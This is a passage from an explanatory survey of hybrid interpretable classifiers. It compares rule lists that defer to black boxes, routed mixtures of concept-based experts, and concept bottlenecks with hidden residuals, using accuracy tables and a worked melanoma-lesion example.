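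Their own method strictly enforces the minimum transparency on the training data and searches for the best rule list that meets it, using up to 300 candidate rules. In one version, the black box is trained first, and the rules can correct its known mistakes. In the other, the rules are learned first, and the black box is then trained with extra weight on the cases the rules don't cover. This specialisation raised the black box's accuracy on its own cases by up to 2.27 points. The largest gain came at 95% transparency, where the black box decides only one case in twenty, so system accuracy rose by only about 0.1 points.

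On an income dataset and an employment dataset, Ferry and colleagues reached a transparency of about 70% with no loss of accuracy, with each of three kinds of black box. This is stronger evidence than Wang and Lin's curves because Ferry and colleagues selected the models on validation data and measured them on separate test data. One employment model had only four rules, such as predicting that an older woman is not employed.

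On the reoffending data, some hybrids were more accurate than the black box. One was right 68.1% of the time, and its three rules decided 42.7% of cases without the black box. These hybrids probably did better because reoffending is hard to predict, and a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the training data that a short rule cannot.

Ferry and colleagues also argue theoretically for a "sweet spot" of transparency. Their upper bound on the chance that a hybrid's error exceeds ε after training on M examples is tightest at some intermediate transparency. But this bound cannot show that a hybrid is more accurate than a black box used alone. If the black box could learn the right answer alone, the standard bound for it is |H|e^(−εM), where |H| is the number of functions it can represent. Whenever that bound is below 1, and therefore informative, the hybrid's bound is higher, because the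 hybrid's black box learns from fewer examples and its simple part can also fail. Ferry and colleagues call their bound loose and advise finding the best transparency by experiment.

*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* is more pessimistic and says that earlier hybrids often keep black-box accuracy only by deferring the vast majority of cases. That description fits the coupon results but not the employment results. The paper's own trees are meant to defer only a small fraction of cases. They can also defer to another sparse model, such as a single decision tree, so that predictions for the deferred cases remain readable.

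### Who gets the explanations

A model with 70% transparency can still leave the people who need an explanation without one. In one of Wang and Lin's census models, two rules explain 71.6% of the labels, but both rules predict a low income, so every prediction of a high income comes from the black box. A skin model built the same way might explain most of its "benign" labels but none of its "melanoma" labels.

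*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) examined who gets explanations from hybrid models. On real datasets, it found that some demographic groups went mostly to the black box while the readable part covered most members of others. A single transparency figure hides this difference. With two groups of equal size, an average of 70% could mean 95% for one and 45% for the other. The figure also doesn't show that the assignment could be arbitrary for individuals. Several hybrids may fit the data about equally well but differ on who gets a readable decision, so whether a person gets one can depend on which model the developer happened to choose.

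### Several experts and a remainder

The rules above use the same table columns as the black box. With images, the black box also receives information that no concept describes, so it should be harder to gain transparency without losing accuracy. In *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to do this by using several readable models instead of one, a method they call "route, interpret, repeat".

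It starts from a trained black box and learns to predict concepts from the black box's internal features. A selector, a small neural network, uses the concept values to choose cases for a first readable model, called an expert. The expert learns to imitate the black box on those cases and explains its labels with logical rules. A new network then learns to handle the rest, and the procedure repeats on that network with a new selector and expert until the experts together cover at least 90% of cases or the last network's accuracy falls below 70%. The last network handles the cases the experts do not cover.

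Splitting the data among experts allows different explanations for the same label. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert uses a solid belly pattern and another uses grey legs, whereas a single model would have to give one general rule for all of these birds. However, a reader has to understand up to six sets of rules, and the selectors that choose among them are not readable.

The table gives accuracy on CUB and AwA2 using two kinds of image network, ResNet and ViT. The last column is for a bottleneck with a hidden residual, described below.

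| Dataset and network | Black box | Plain bottleneck | Experts, on the share they keep | Whole routed system | Hidden residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet | 88% | 65% | 86% (of 90%) | 84% | 85% |
| CUB, ViT | 92% | 86% | 91% (of 95%) | 90% | 91% |
| AwA2, ResNet | 89% | 88% | 87% (of 91%) | 86% | 87% |
| AwA2, ViT | 99% | 94% | 97% (of 94%) | 94% | 98% |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts do not compromise the black box's performance, but they compare the experts' accuracy on the easier images with the black box's accuracy on all of them. The whole system is two to five points less accurate than the black box. In the first row, the experts were right on 86% of the nine tenths of images they handled, and the system was right on 84% overall, so the last network was right on only about 66% of the remainder, give or take ten points for rounding. The original black box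 also did poorly on such images. If it also got 66% of them right, it must have got about 90% of the experts' images right, four points more than the experts did.

Even so, routing helped a great deal where the plain bottleneck was weak. On CUB with a ResNet, it recovered 19 of the 23 missing points and kept a readable rule for 90% of the birds. It didn't help on AwA2, where the plain bottleneck was at least as accurate and explained every label. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to AwA2's rich concept annotations. Some bottlenecks in *AnyBottle* match their black boxes even without manual annotations, so routing has no accuracy to recover there either.

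The later experts receive the harder images, so routing also shows where human help would be most useful. On CUB with a ViT, Ghosh and colleagues corrected 20 concepts for only the images sent to the last two experts, and the experts' accuracy rose from 91% to 96%.

### Routing compared with a hidden residual

The main alternative to routing is to leave every case with the bottleneck and add a correction from the black box. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn a trained network into a bottleneck by measuring how strongly each concept appears in the network's internal features. A linear label predictor g then computes scores from these concept values. In the hybrid version, they freeze g and train a second linear function r on all the features to make up for what the concepts miss. The final score is

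g(concepts) + r(features).

The second term is the residual. DeCoDe's unnamed features play a similar role.

| Dataset | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual | Labels the residual must have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% | at least 9.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% | at least 16.0% |
| CUB | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% | at least 2.2% |

The last column follows from the accuracies, since each extra correct label is one the residual changed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the residual changes the label only when the concepts give a wrong one, but they warn that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

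The difference between deferring and routing is clearest when both systems give the same answers. Suppose a bottleneck labels 800 of 1,000 lesions correctly and a black box labels 900 correctly.

| | Lesions | Bottleneck correct | Black box correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the bottleneck | 700 | 640 | 650 |
| Sent to the black box | 300 | 160 | 250 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 900 |

Routing labels 640 + 250 = 890 lesions correctly. Suppose that on the 300 lesions it receives, the black box changes 120 of the labels the bottleneck would have given, correcting 105 and making 15 wrong. If a residual makes the same 120 changes, the two systems give every lesion the same label, but people can check them to different degrees.

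| | Routing | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 890 | 890 |
| Labels computed from concepts alone | 700 | 0 |
| Labels that the concepts alone would also give | 880 | 880 |

*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* proposes the Sidechannel Independence Score as a measure for models of the second kind. The score is the share of labels that stay the same when the hidden part is switched off. Here it is 88%, the last row as a share of all cases. An estimate from 1,000 random cases has at most a 1.4% chance of being more than five points off.

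An 88% score does not make the model 88% transparent, however, because the residual can still stop a correction to the concepts from changing the label. In the original points system, a lesion with only an atypical network and a veil scores four, and three is enough for "melanoma". Suppose the residual adds 1.2. The label is "melanoma" with or without it, so the lesion counts towards the 88%. If a dermatologist then sees that there is no veil, the concepts alone give two points, which means "benign", but the total is 3.2 and the label stays "melanoma". A routed system that kept this lesion would have changed its label to "benign". Routing leaves 300 of the 1,000 lesions with no explanation, while the residual weakens the explanation for all of them.

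Routing isn't always better than the residual system. It left 180 lesions without a concept-based explanation, even though the black box gave them the same label as the bottleneck. If most people only want to know whether the concepts support the label, the residual system can show this for every lesion, but it is a poor choice if they need to correct the model or rely on its stated reasons.

Experiments mostly confirm this weakness. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained classifiers on misleading photographs, such as tables that always had a dog beside them, and then deleted the link between "dog" and "table". Accuracy on new photographs rose by 9.3 points without a residual but only 5.8 points with one, because the residual could still use information about dogs. In a second experiment, however, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete, and the gains were almost equal, at 9.9 and 9.4 points.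 *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that adding a residual raised accuracy slightly but did not make corrections to individual concepts significantly more effective. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) says that the residual preserves accuracy but makes the model less faithful to the bottleneck.

If enough information bypasses the bottleneck, a model can predict labels without using its concepts. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) tested hybrid models, which predict labels from both concepts and other features. When the concepts carried no useful information, these models did as well as an ordinary network, which suggests that they learned to give the concepts little weight. Rounding the concept values on CUB substantially reduced the accuracy of a plain bottleneck model but barely affected the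 hybrid models.

Routing also makes it easier to check a system before use. Ferry and colleagues suggest that a developer could certify the rules for the region they cover and have a committee of experts regularly review the black box's decisions outside it. At a transparency of 70%, the committee would be responsible for the other 30% of cases. If the model uses a residual instead, the hidden part contributes to every decision, so every region would need expert review.
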